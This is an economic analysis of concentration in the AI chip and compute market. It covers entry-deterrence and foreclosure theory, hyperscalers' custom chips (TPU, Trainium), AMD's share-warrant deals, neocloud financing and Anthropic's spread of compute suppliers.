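A large customer may make its own chips even if the supplier offers a discount to keep it. One reason is that the supplier may not keep its promise. A company that accepts a discount and disbands its design team loses the threat that won the discount, and the supplier can raise the price later. A finished design also gives the buyer more bargaining power than a plan. Before spending the $3 billion, the buyer of 400,000 chips in the example would pay up to $22,500 for a merchant chip, but afterward it would pay no more than $15,000. A discount also does not help a customer that fears losing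 its supply altogether.

A dominant supplier may even want a rival. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini (1988) considered customers who must spend money before they can use a product and who expect the monopolist to raise its price once they have. If that expectation keeps them away, the monopolist can gain by letting a competitor in later, because the prospect of competition reassures them. Programming for a particular chip requires this kind of upfront spending. The argument applies best to a new chip with few users, and much less to Nvidia's chips.

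### Why entry can fail

Whether a rival enters depends on the price it expects after entry, which the dominant firm can influence. Michael Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, showed how a firm might keep spare capacity so that a newcomer expects it to increase output and drive the price down. Avinash Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined whether the firm would actually do this after entry. He found that capacity can make the threat believable, because the firm has already paid for it and can produce more at little extra cost. But in his model a firm never builds capacity that it would leave idle before entry, so capacity that keeps rivals out can look like ordinary capacity in full use.

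Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to suppliers could have the same effect. If it has to pay for memory and other parts anyway, it will do better to sell chips at a discount than to leave the parts unused. A company considering its own chip might therefore plan for a merchant price of $20,000, even if today's price is $30,000, and conclude that it needs 600,000 chips. Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while it can sell everything it makes at full price. But a chip takes years to design, so the company has to consider whether the shortage will have ended by the time its own chip is ready.

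Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can also benefit from making its rivals' production more expensive. It does not have to sell below cost or drive anyone out of the market, and it can gain even if its own costs rise, so long as the price it can charge rises by more. Suppose that heavy bidding for memory adds $5,000 to the cost of every AI chip. If Nvidia passes on the whole increase, a merchant chip costs $35,000 and a buyer's own chip costs $20,000, so the threshold stays at 200,000. If long-term contracts protect Nvidia from the increase and it keeps its price at $30,000, the threshold rises to 300,000. Expensive memory therefore discourages entry into chip design only to the extent that newcomers pay more for it than Nvidia does, or Nvidia absorbs some of the increase.

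Software can discourage a newcomer in two ways, both of which appear in the table. Rewriting programs built on Nvidia's CUDA adds to the fixed cost, and programs that run poorly on the new chip raise its effective cost by reducing the work it can do. Both matter less to a company that runs a few very large models and can rewrite its own code than to a company that sells chips and has to persuade thousands of customers to rewrite theirs. Theory therefore predicts that companies designing chips for their own use can enter more easily.

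Finally, the threshold applies only if a newcomer can buy as many components as it wants. If TSMC has room to package only 150,000 of its chips, the company in the example saves $2.25 billion after spending $3 billion on the design, so it loses money however many chips it could use. A newcomer that does obtain packaging and memory adds to the demand for them, which can strengthen TSMC and the memory makers by making them less dependent on Nvidia's orders.

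### Mergers that provoke other mergers

A supplier and its customer can also merge, which economists call vertical integration. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) describes a common argument that such mergers are harmless. If a supplier with 10 per cent of its market merges with a customer that has 10 per cent of its own, other firms still have 90 per cent of each market, so the merger gives nobody more monopoly power.

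Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, built a model in which a vertical merger harms competitors. Two suppliers sell an input to two competing manufacturers. One supplier merges with one manufacturer and stops selling to the other manufacturer on competitive terms. The remaining supplier no longer faces real competition for the independent manufacturer's business, so it raises its price. The independent manufacturer's costs go up, and its merged rival takes some of its customers.

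The independent manufacturer can respond by merging with the remaining supplier, which is profitable for the pair if the manufacturer loses more from the higher price than the supplier gains. This counter-merger would remove the extra cost and much of the benefit of the first merger. To avoid this, the first merged company can keep offering the input to the independent manufacturer at a price that is high, but not high enough to make the counter-merger worthwhile. A company can therefore use its control of an input to harm a rival without provoking a visible response.

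The main criticism of the model is that it requires the merged company to commit to a price that it would later want to cut. Once the remaining supplier has raised its price, the merged company could make money by charging slightly less and winning the independent manufacturer's orders. The remaining supplier would cut its price in response, and competition would bring the price back down. Hart and Tirole were among the economists who rejected the assumption that a company could make such a commitment. The result also depends on having only two suppliers, because if there were a third, two would still compete for the independent manufacturer's business after the merger.

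Three companies supply memory for AI chips, so the model gives little reason to expect foreclosure if one of them merged with a chip designer, at least when the other two have memory to spare. Packaging depends much more heavily on one firm, TSMC, but TSMC has no AI chips of its own to protect, so it lacks the merged company's motive for foreclosure. Google fits the model better because it designs chips and competes with other AI developers. It could refuse to let rivals use its TPUs, which would leave Nvidia with less competition for their business. But Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so it evidently expects to profit more from serving this rival than from shutting it out.

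In Hart and Tirole's own analysis, firms can choose among many types of contract. When some merge, the others can stay independent, leave the industry or integrate too. Hart and Tirole call the last response bandwagoning. If bandwagoning spread among AI companies, chip design would gain several new competitors. A developer without its own chips could still be worse off, because many of its potential suppliers would also be its competitors.

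Firms can have good reasons to integrate even if nobody is threatening them. Akimitsu recalls Joseph Spengler's 1950 finding that a chain of monopolies, each selling to the next, charges more and produces less than a single integrated firm would, because each adds its own profit margin. A cloud company that makes its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's margin, and some of the saving may reach its customers. Vertical integration alone therefore doesn't show that a company feared foreclosure.

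### Why AI models may end up with few suppliers

Fixed costs could also reduce the number of companies that develop AI models. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that training a model costs a great deal, while each use of it costs relatively little. One model can also serve many industries. A developer with more customers can therefore spread its training costs further. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. If the cost of a leading model rises faster than the market, fewer developers can recover it. They call this a "growing force towards natural monopoly", a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

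The number of developers the market can support depends on whether their earnings grow faster than the cost of staying at the frontier. Suppose developers together earn $120 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support at most 12 of them. If the cost triples in a year, there is room for only 8 if earnings double, but 16 if they quadruple. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which will happen. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so demand can grow much faster than the past trend in training costs, but revenue doesn't subtract the cost of running the models.

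There was little sign of monopoly in AI when Korinek and Vipra wrote. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that surpassed the original version on a popular public ranking. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. They worry more about what may follow, because many digital platforms went through years of costly competition before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. An AI developer could also pull ahead in a way that platforms could not, by using a better model to build the next one faster.

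If a few developers come to dominate AI models, each will need far more chips, and more of them will need enough to justify designing their own. Concentration among model developers could therefore reduce concentration in chip design. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra expected the high profits from scarce chips, along with government subsidies, to draw investment into new capacity, but they also expected access to compute to remain a bottleneck for several years.

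Fixed costs are a less convincing explanation for Nvidia's own position. At a gross margin of about three-quarters, Nvidia made roughly $83 billion in gross profit on AI computing products in nine months of 2025, enough to cover the illustrative $3 billion design cost more than 25 times. Competition would reduce the margin, so the market could not support that many designers, but it could support more than a few if design costs were the only obstacle. Better products, CUDA and access to scarce components probably explain more of Nvidia's dominance.

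Korinek and Vipra also warned about cloud companies that both supply AI developers and compete with them. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing rival models, and they thought it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, as the theory of countervailing power would predict for a customer that feared its supplier. But OpenAI was growing so quickly that it might have needed more than one supplier even if it trusted Microsoft completely.

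## Have the largest chip buyers become chip makers?

Google and Amazon now run much of their AI work on chips they designed, and both are starting to sell those chips to other companies. Microsoft and Meta have also designed chips but have produced far fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic are still preparing theirs. None of the six owns a chip factory, so "chip maker" here means a company that decides what a chip should do and pays others to produce it.

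### Six programmes and their motives

Google's programme is the oldest, having begun in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Google's engineers later explained that if people had used its voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have needed about twice as many data centres, and that a specialised chip was cheaper. The Indian Express' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges* says the resulting chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), is mainly used to run Google's own products, such as Search and YouTube. TPUs now make up about three-quarters of Google's compute. Nvidia controlled little that Google needed in 2013, so Google didn't start making TPUs in response to concentrated control, though their rapid growth since 2022 may be such a response.

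Amazon announced its first Trainium chip in 2020, also before the boom. In October 2025 it opened Project Rainier, a computing cluster for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* (2025). In its first-quarter 2026 results, Amazon (2026) reported receiving more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, over half of them Trainiums. The Trainiums probably supplied much less than half of the new computing power. If the total were 1.1 million Trainium2s and 1 million Nvidia Blackwells, the Trainiums would provide about 0.7 million H100e and the Blackwells 2.5 million. Any newer Trainium3 chips in the total would narrow the gap.

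Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gives cost as the main reason for the programme. He told investors in October 2026 that running on its own chip gave Amazon "structural cost advantages" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023. In 2025 the press reported that the next version was at least six months late, and Microsoft introduced it in January 2026. Reuters reported that Meta scrapped an early in-house chip in 2022 after a small trial and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips instead. Meta later used its own chip to rank posts and advertisements. Epoch AI leaves both companies' chips out of its ownership estimates, saying they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

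OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design chips with Broadcom and install ten gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. Anthropic has disclosed little about its plans. According to a Bloomberg article published by the Indian newspaper Mint in August 2026, it has hired an experienced chip designer from Google, and SK Hynix has been approached about memory for Anthropic's chip.

The same article gives several motives for these programmes. The AI developers want chips that suit their own models. Anthropic has also taken "aggressive steps" to rely less on Nvidia, including contracts for chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Cloud companies are short of chips because they are adding data centres faster than suppliers can fill them. Price is a motive too. Nvidia charges about $30,000 for a high-end chip, and in 2026 it reportedly told some of its largest customers that many servers containing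 its chips would cost over 15 per cent more.

### Did the companies that needed the most chips enter?

The threshold model predicts that only companies with a very large need for chips will design their own. The two companies that produce custom chips in large numbers, Google and Amazon, are both huge buyers. But Microsoft was Nvidia's largest customer in 2025, buying more than twice as much as Google or Amazon, and its own chip programme is still small. Oracle, another of the largest owners of compute, has agreed to offer its customers Google's TPUs. Large demand for chips therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a company to design its own.

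Experience probably explains part of the difference. Mint reports that companies rarely get a chip right on the first attempt. Google is on its eighth generation, so its early mistakes are behind it. Microsoft also had to serve OpenAI, whose models already ran on Nvidia's chips, and moving them would have added to the cost.

The saving on each chip is smaller than the difference in purchase price. iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center*, a Czech article based on Bloomberg's reporting, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Amazon's Trainium3 costs $20,000 to $25,000, compared with $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia processor, the GB200. Amazon's advantage falls to about 14 per cent once the analysts include running costs and the chips' actual performance.

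On these figures, Amazon would save about $7,400 (14 per cent of $53,000) for each Nvidia chip it replaced. At the illustrative design cost of $3 billion, it would have to replace about 400,000 Nvidia chips to break even. The 1.1 million Trainiums in the earlier example match the combined peak speed of about 290,000 Blackwells, so a year of deliveries at that rate would not quite cover the cost. If the design cost only $0.5 billion, Amazon would break even after about 67,000 replacements, or roughly three months. Amazon is therefore probably above the threshold, but a company with a tenth of its volume might not be.

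Software also makes it harder to switch chips. In 2025 Anthropic assigned dozens of developers, helped by Amazon's staff, to get more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips working. One software company gave up on switching to Trainium even with Amazon's help. Joe Fioti, who runs the software firm Luminal, says programmers have to adjust more by hand on Trainium than on Nvidia's chips. He got Trainium2 to generate images faster and more cheaply than a comparable Nvidia chip, but found that level of performance very hard to reach.

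Amazon is trying to make it easier to switch to its Trainium chips with tools that convert programs written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework. The startup Reactor moved one of its models within a few months, with some help from AI coding tools. It is waiting for Amazon to supply more chips before moving others.

### From own use to outside sales

A company that designs a chip for itself takes its own orders away from Nvidia. If it sells the chip, it can also compete for other companies' orders. Google rented TPUs to cloud customers for years, but those customers had to run their programs in Google's data centres. In April 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that it would begin selling TPU hardware to selected customers (MarketBeat, 2026). TPUs now run inside Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).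 Google announced a deal with Oracle in October. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that Google also has an agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure company, and more than 100 significant TPU customers, most of whom started by renting.

Amazon is about a year and a half behind. Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026) reports that Jassy first said in July 2026 that there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside Amazon's cloud. By October he intended to start at the end of 2027. Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes that Amazon has not published prices or a way to order.

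Jassy also explained why a company might keep a chip it could sell. A sale brings in money at once, but Amazon earns more revenue and cash in total by renting the chip out for five or six years. He expects to revisit the choice about once a year. He thinks "effectively two" companies, which he did not name, have both a large cloud business and a chip strong enough to sell. If he is right, very few firms can enter the merchant market this way.

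How much Google's TPU sales help buyers depends on the price. In August an analyst at Morgan Stanley assumed that Google would earn a gross margin of 30 per cent on these sales, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026). An investor whose firm owns Alphabet shares, quoted in The Standard's *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*, saw no reason for the margin to differ much from Nvidia's. A TPU that costs $10,000 to produce would sell for about $14,300 at a 30 per cent margin and for $40,000 at 75 per cent. At the higher margin, buyers would gain another supplier, which protects them against losing access, but would save little money.

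Alphabet doesn't publish its TPU revenue or margins, and investment banks' forecasts of its 2027 revenue from the chips vary widely. *Google* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, cites $62.5 billion from TD Cowen and $99 billion from Wells Fargo, and Morgan Stanley expects $84 billion. All three exceed the $56 billion of AI chips that Broadcom expects to sell to all its customers in 2026.

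### Signed contracts and working chips

Most of the largest figures in this business are for chips that customers have agreed to use in the future. In April 2026 Amazon said that Anthropic had committed to up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and OpenAI to about two gigawatts starting in 2027. Five gigawatts is more than three times the capacity that Anthropic was estimated to have from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. OpenAI's two gigawatts roughly equal its total capacity then.

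Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026 it expanded its agreements with Google and Amazon by several gigawatts, and Epoch AI reports that Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt of Trainium chips running for Anthropic during 2026. The table compares what the companies promised with what they had delivered by late 2026.

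| Agreement | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium for Anthropic | up to 5 gigawatts | nearly 500,000 chips at Project Rainier in October 2025, and more since |
| Amazon's Trainium for OpenAI | about 2 gigawatts | none due before 2027 |
| Google's TPUs for Anthropic | up to 1 million chips, then several more gigawatts | some in use, number not public |
| Google's TPUs for customers' own sites | most of the revenue due in 2027 | some running at Meta |
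| OpenAI's chip with Broadcom | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | chip still in preparation |

Amazon also publishes a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) for its chip business. In February 2026 Amazon put it at more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor. The figure rose to more than $20 billion in April and, according to Amazon (2026), to more than $25 billion in July. The April figure also included Nitro, a chip that manages Amazon's servers, so part of the doubling may come from counting another product. None of these figures shows Amazon's revenue from AI chips alone.

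A larger figure, about $50 billion, is Jassy's estimate of what the business would earn if it sold its chips as Nvidia does, including to Amazon's own cloud, and is not what customers pay Amazon. In the same investor call, he put customers' commitments to Trainium at more than $225 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That is more than 11 times the annual run rate of the whole chip business at the time, so most of it is for capacity that Amazon has yet to install. The total also depends heavily on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If either grew more slowly than it expects, Amazon might have trouble finding another customer for gigawatts of Trainium.

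### The companies behind a custom chip

Google decides what a TPU should do and writes the software for it. Broadcom turns the plan into a circuit that a factory can produce, supplies some of the parts and arranges for TSMC to manufacture the chip. Broadcom also works with Meta and OpenAI, so several companies that want to depend less on Nvidia now depend on the same design partner. Google has also made a deal with Marvell, a Broadcom competitor, to help develop Google's chips. The deal may be a small response to that dependence, and Mint presents it as part of a wider effort to have more suppliers.

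The chips still come from TSMC. Jassy told investors that all makers of advanced chips use the same supplier, which can deliver only a limited number a year and gives each customer an allocation. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, named TSMC's capacity as one of the main obstacles to selling Trainium. Under a fixed allocation, every Trainium that Amazon sells to another company is one fewer for its own cloud. Google has a similar problem. As it started selling TPUs for other companies' data centres, it planned to use more outside computing capacity because it couldn't build its own data centres fast enough.

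Custom chips don't reduce the need for memory either. Higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 (Millward, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, 2026). The next Trainium, due in the second half of 2027, will have twice the memory of the current one (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*, 2026). Google's newest variant for running models, the 8i Max, joins two chips in one package to get more memory and computing power. Anthropic's chip will need high-bandwidth memory from the same three suppliers that serve Nvidia.

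The effect on concentration is therefore very different at each layer. If TPUs took ten percentage points of the chip-design market from Nvidia, Nvidia and Google's combined contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would fall from about 4,550 to 3,810. If TSMC packaged the TPUs too, its 90 per cent share of advanced packaging would not change, nor would that layer's index of 8,100. TSMC might gain bargaining power, since it could choose among more large customers.

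### Nvidia's best customers

The companies that design their own chips still buy large numbers of Nvidia's. Mint describes the cloud companies as Nvidia's largest buyers. In October 2025 Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was "buying a lot of Nvidia" (CRN, *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*, 2025). Six months later Amazon announced plans to install over a million more Nvidia chips, starting in 2026. Google spent about as much with Nvidia in 2025 as Amazon did, although TPUs made up most of its own compute.

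These purchases do not prove that the custom chips have failed. Cloud companies need Nvidia's chips for customers whose programs rely on CUDA. Because demand is growing so fast, a company can also buy more from Nvidia each year while Nvidia's share of its chips falls. Without TPUs, Google would presumably have bought more Nvidia chips if it could get them, leaving fewer for other buyers.

The evidence on price gives less support to the idea that custom chips have weakened Nvidia. In Katz's model, buyers that can make their own chips get a lower price. Yet Nvidia's reported price rises in 2026 reached some of its largest customers, and its gross margin was still about three-quarters. Higher memory prices may explain some of the increase. If Galbraith was right that buyers lose their bargaining power in a shortage, the hyperscalers' power may show only after the current shortage ends, and there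 is no sign of it ending yet. Jassy expects demand to exceed Amazon's capacity through 2027 and has described the demand already waiting for 2028 as "striking".

### Who owns the additional compute?

Google has the largest fleet of AI chips mainly because of its TPUs. Its other chips amounted to only about 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with the 2.3 million that Epoch AI estimates for Meta. If Google had spent its TPU money on other chips, it would probably have got less compute. At $30,000 per Blackwell, the roughly $12.5 billion it spent on TPUs in 2025 would have bought about 1 million H100e from Nvidia. Google had about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs at the end of that year. If only half of those were new, the money bought nearly twice as much compute as it would have from Nvidia.

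Such a saving should make ownership more concentrated, and the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute did rise in 2024 and 2025. Custom chips can explain only part of the rise, because Microsoft, Meta and Oracle expanded mainly with chips they bought from others. The hyperscalers could also spend far more than smaller buyers, so they would probably have gained some share even if Google and Amazon had never designed a chip.

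Selling chips could spread ownership more widely, depending on who buys them. Two of Google's best-known buyers so far, Meta and Oracle, are hyperscalers themselves. A TPU sold to Meta reduces Google's share of ownership but leaves the five companies' combined share unchanged. The sale to Crux AI, which is not one of the five, could lower that combined share.

Amazon's plan to sell Trainium leaves the same question open. Companies that already use the chip through Amazon's cloud include Pinterest, Uber and Nasdaq, none of which is a hyperscaler. If companies like these bought Trainiums for their own data centres, ownership would become a little less concentrated. But they could keep renting from Amazon, as most companies do now, and avoid the cost and trouble of running their own machines.

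## Have rival chip makers, new cloud companies and industry alliances gained ground?

Most buyers of AI chips will never design one, but they can buy from AMD or a start-up instead of Nvidia, and rent from neoclouds instead of hyperscalers. Chip makers and cloud companies have also formed alliances to replace the technology that connects Nvidia's chips. AMD and the neoclouds have grown very quickly, but Nvidia has grown about as fast as AMD. Nvidia also supplies most of the neoclouds' chips, so the neoclouds' growth threatens the hyperscalers more than it threatens Nvidia.

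### AMD's growth

AMD's data-centre revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 107 per cent in a year, according to StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the company's investor call. In the third quarter it reached $8.5 billion, up 97 per cent. These figures include both AI chips and general-purpose server processors. Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026) reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said sales of server processors had more than doubled, so AMD's revenue from AI chips must have grown by less than 97 per cent.

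Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in a quarter that ended a month after AMD's, up 110 per cent. AMD's data-centre revenue was therefore 7.9 per cent of Nvidia's, down from about 8.5 per cent a year earlier. AMD expects to start catching up in the fourth quarter, when it forecasts that its data-centre revenue will rise by about half as it ships more of its newest AI chip, the MI450. Nvidia forecasts growth of about 12 per cent in total revenue. If both forecasts are right, and Nvidia's data-centre business grows as fast as the whole company, AMD's data-centre revenue will be between 10 and 11 per cent of Nvidia's. For 2027, AMD forecasts total revenue growth above 80 per cent and Nvidia about 75 per cent, so the gap would then narrow only slowly.

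Su told investors in November that AMD had more demand than it could supply, and Nvidia also sells every AI chip it can make. While that lasts, AMD's sales do not take customers from Nvidia, but they may leave it with fewer components, because TSMC makes both companies' chips and both need high-bandwidth memory.

AMD earns less than Nvidia on what it sells. Its gross margin was 54 per cent in the third quarter, so customers paid about $2.20 for each dollar of production cost, compared with about $4 at Nvidia. AMD's figure also covers chips for games consoles and personal computers, so the gap for AI chips alone could be different. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company blames higher component costs on orders it had already priced, and plans new prices to recover some of those costs. Competition from AMD has not visibly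 forced Nvidia to charge less.

### How AMD pays customers to buy its chips

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts of AMD's AI chips over several years. This was a risk because AMD had struggled with software and networking problems, according to The Decoder's *AMD signs a long term deal to supply OpenAI*. In return AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, or right, to buy 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. AMD described the warrant as a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement.

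AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing to the American markets regulator, sets out how the exchange works. OpenAI first made a binding order for one gigawatt of MI450 chips. When AMD has delivered them, OpenAI earns the right to a first batch of shares, and it earns further batches as its purchases rise to six gigawatts. Chips that a cloud company buys for OpenAI count too. AMD's share price must also reach a target for each batch, rising to $600 for the last one, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions that AMD has not published. OpenAI then pays one cent a share, or gives up a few of the shares instead of paying cash:

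X = Y(A − B) / A

*Y* is the number of shares it claims, *A* the market price, *B* the one-cent price and *X* the number of shares it receives. If it claimed 10 million shares at a market price of $450, it would give up about 222 of them. It could sell the rest and use the money to buy more chips. It loses the right to any shares it has not earned by October 2030.

This arrangement suits a customer short of cash. Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025) notes that OpenAI had told investors to expect $13 billion of revenue that year and no profit until 2029. The shares work like a rebate on the chips, except that AMD's shareholders pay for it. AMD had about 1.62 billion shares, so OpenAI would end up with 9 per cent of the company and everyone else's stake would shrink by the same proportion. Existing shareholders gain only if the deal raises AMD's total value by about 10 per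 cent. AMD's share price was $164.67 on the last trading day before the announcement, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*, so the required increase was about $26 billion. Soon afterwards the share price had risen by about a third, so investors thought the deal was worth the cost, though they may also have been buying AI companies' shares for other reasons.

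Meta signed a similar deal in February 2026, also for six gigawatts and 160 million shares. *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, values Meta's chips at up to $60 billion, or $10 billion a gigawatt. The table uses that price to show how large the rebate could be, with the shares divided equally among the gigawatts because AMD has not disclosed the actual schedule.

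| AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares | Shares earned per gigawatt | As a share of a $10 billion purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 (before the OpenAI deal) | $26 billion | $4.4 billion | 44% |
| $454 (late November 2026) | $73 billion | $12.1 billion | 121% |
| $600 (OpenAI's last target) | $96 billion | $16 billion | 160% |

The November price comes from Scott's *AMD (NASDAQ* (2026), which valued each warrant at $72.6 billion if the customer earned all of it. At that price, the shares would be worth more than the chips if the chips cost $10 billion a gigawatt. The chips may cost more, however, and at $20 billion a gigawatt the shares would be worth about 60 per cent as much as the chips. Neither customer could have counted on AMD's share price nearly tripling, and OpenAI cannot earn its last batch of shares until the price reaches $600. Reuters reports that Meta's warrant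 has no price targets, while Evertiq's *AMD and Meta sign multi-year deal for up to 6GW* (2026) reports that it does.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the agreement would help Meta diversify its compute, which sounds like a response to dependence on Nvidia. But a customer that expects to recover nearly half the price in shares may be choosing the cheaper chip. Bob O'Donnell, an industry analyst quoted by Reuters, thinks the incentives played a role but that customers also badly wanted a serious alternative to Nvidia. Anthropic's deal fits his view a little better, because it does not include a warrant. Anthropic will take up to two gigawatts from 2027, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in return for shares, which helps Anthropic pay for the chips without making them cheaper.

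Other suppliers now offer their customers warrants too. Marvell gave Google the right to buy shares worth up to $12.2 billion, and Qualcomm gave Amazon warrants in a $60 billion deal for AI chips. But a university or small business that buys AMD's chips gets no stake in the company, so the new competition benefits the largest buyers most.

Few of the promised chips are running yet. Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle had begun using Helios, AMD's first complete cabinet of AI servers built around the MI450. That month TensorWave, a new cloud company, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years. TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed, and the first of OpenAI's capacity was due in 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About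 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).

### Chip start-ups

A start-up has to cover the cost of designing a chip before it has many customers, so one very large order can decide its future. When Cerebras, an American chip maker, first applied to list its shares, in 2024, it reported revenue of $136 million for six months, 87 per cent of it from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It has since won a $20 billion commitment from OpenAI, which received warrants to buy Cerebras shares in return. Cerebras has far more business than before, but it still relies heavily on one customer.

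The British company Graphcore never found a customer of that size. It raised about $700 million from investors, sold only $2.7 million of products in 2022, and agreed to be taken over by the Japanese investment group SoftBank in 2024. Larger chip makers have absorbed the technology of more promising start-ups. Nvidia licensed Groq's designs at the end of 2025, and AMD agreed in 2026 to buy Taalas, which builds chips around individual AI models. The purchase may make AMD a stronger competitor, but it will leave one fewer independent chip designer.

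### Where neoclouds get their money and chips

Most neoclouds began without the cash to buy tens of thousands of chips. A neocloud usually starts by signing a long contract with a large customer, then borrows against the contract and the chips, and repays the loan from the customer's rent. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as security. Lenders rely on the customer's ability to pay at least as much as on the neocloud's. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so the largest neocloud grew mainly by serving a hyperscaler.

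Customers may sign a contract with a neocloud before it has a building. Anthropic has agreed to pay the neocloud Lambda about $41.3 billion for Nvidia chips through 2034, but either company can cancel $34.9 billion of that if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its site in time.

Nvidia supplies financial help as well as chips. Tom's Hardware reports that it has $32 billion of agreements to sell hardware to neoclouds and take a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Its guarantees for other companies' obligations could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Nvidia's backing reduces the risk for lenders that doubt OpenAI can pay rent for 20 years.

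Nvidia has reasons to want neoclouds as customers. Hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon can replace some of Nvidia's chips with their own, while neoclouds have to buy from a supplier such as Nvidia. Neoclouds also reportedly pay more for each chip. Selling more to companies that cannot make chips reduces Nvidia's losses if a hyperscaler leaves and weakens the hyperscalers' bargaining position.

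Hyperscalers accounted for about 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, down from about 69 per cent a year earlier. Nvidia sold them $60.1 billion of data-centre products, up 71 per cent in a year, while sales to a category it calls "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise" rose 195 per cent to $47.5 billion. The shift may be slowing, because sales to hyperscalers grew by 23 per cent from the previous quarter and sales to the other category by 18 per cent.

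That other category includes neoclouds that rent chips to anyone, manufacturers that use them in factories, and ordinary companies that run AI on their own premises. Nvidia's total combines their purchases without a breakdown, so the 195 per cent growth cannot be read as the growth of neoclouds.

The split also classifies chips by who bought them, not who uses them. When CoreWeave buys chips and rents them to Meta, the sale counts outside the hyperscale category, although a hyperscaler uses the chips. Some of the apparent shift could therefore be hyperscalers renting capacity they would once have bought, which would make ownership of compute less concentrated but not its use.

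### Developers with many suppliers

Anthropic filed to list its shares in 2026 and had to disclose its main compute contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts their total at $782 billion to $807 billion, a range that combines minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. The contracts are with eight named companies, but the chips come from four designers.

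| Designer of the chips | Companies supplying them to Anthropic | Value of contracts | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google, Broadcom and other TPU providers | $401–426 billion | 52% |
| Nvidia | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | $251 billion | 32% |
| Amazon | Amazon (may include some Nvidia chips) | at least $110 billion | 14% |
| AMD | AMD | over $20 billion | 3% |

Anthropic has spread its purchases over many suppliers but still depends on one chip designer, Google, for about half of them. Its purchases are nearly as concentrated as the world market for chip design, which Nvidia leads. The concentration index, the sum of the designers' squared shares, is about 3,900 for Anthropic's purchases and at least 4,550 for the world market.

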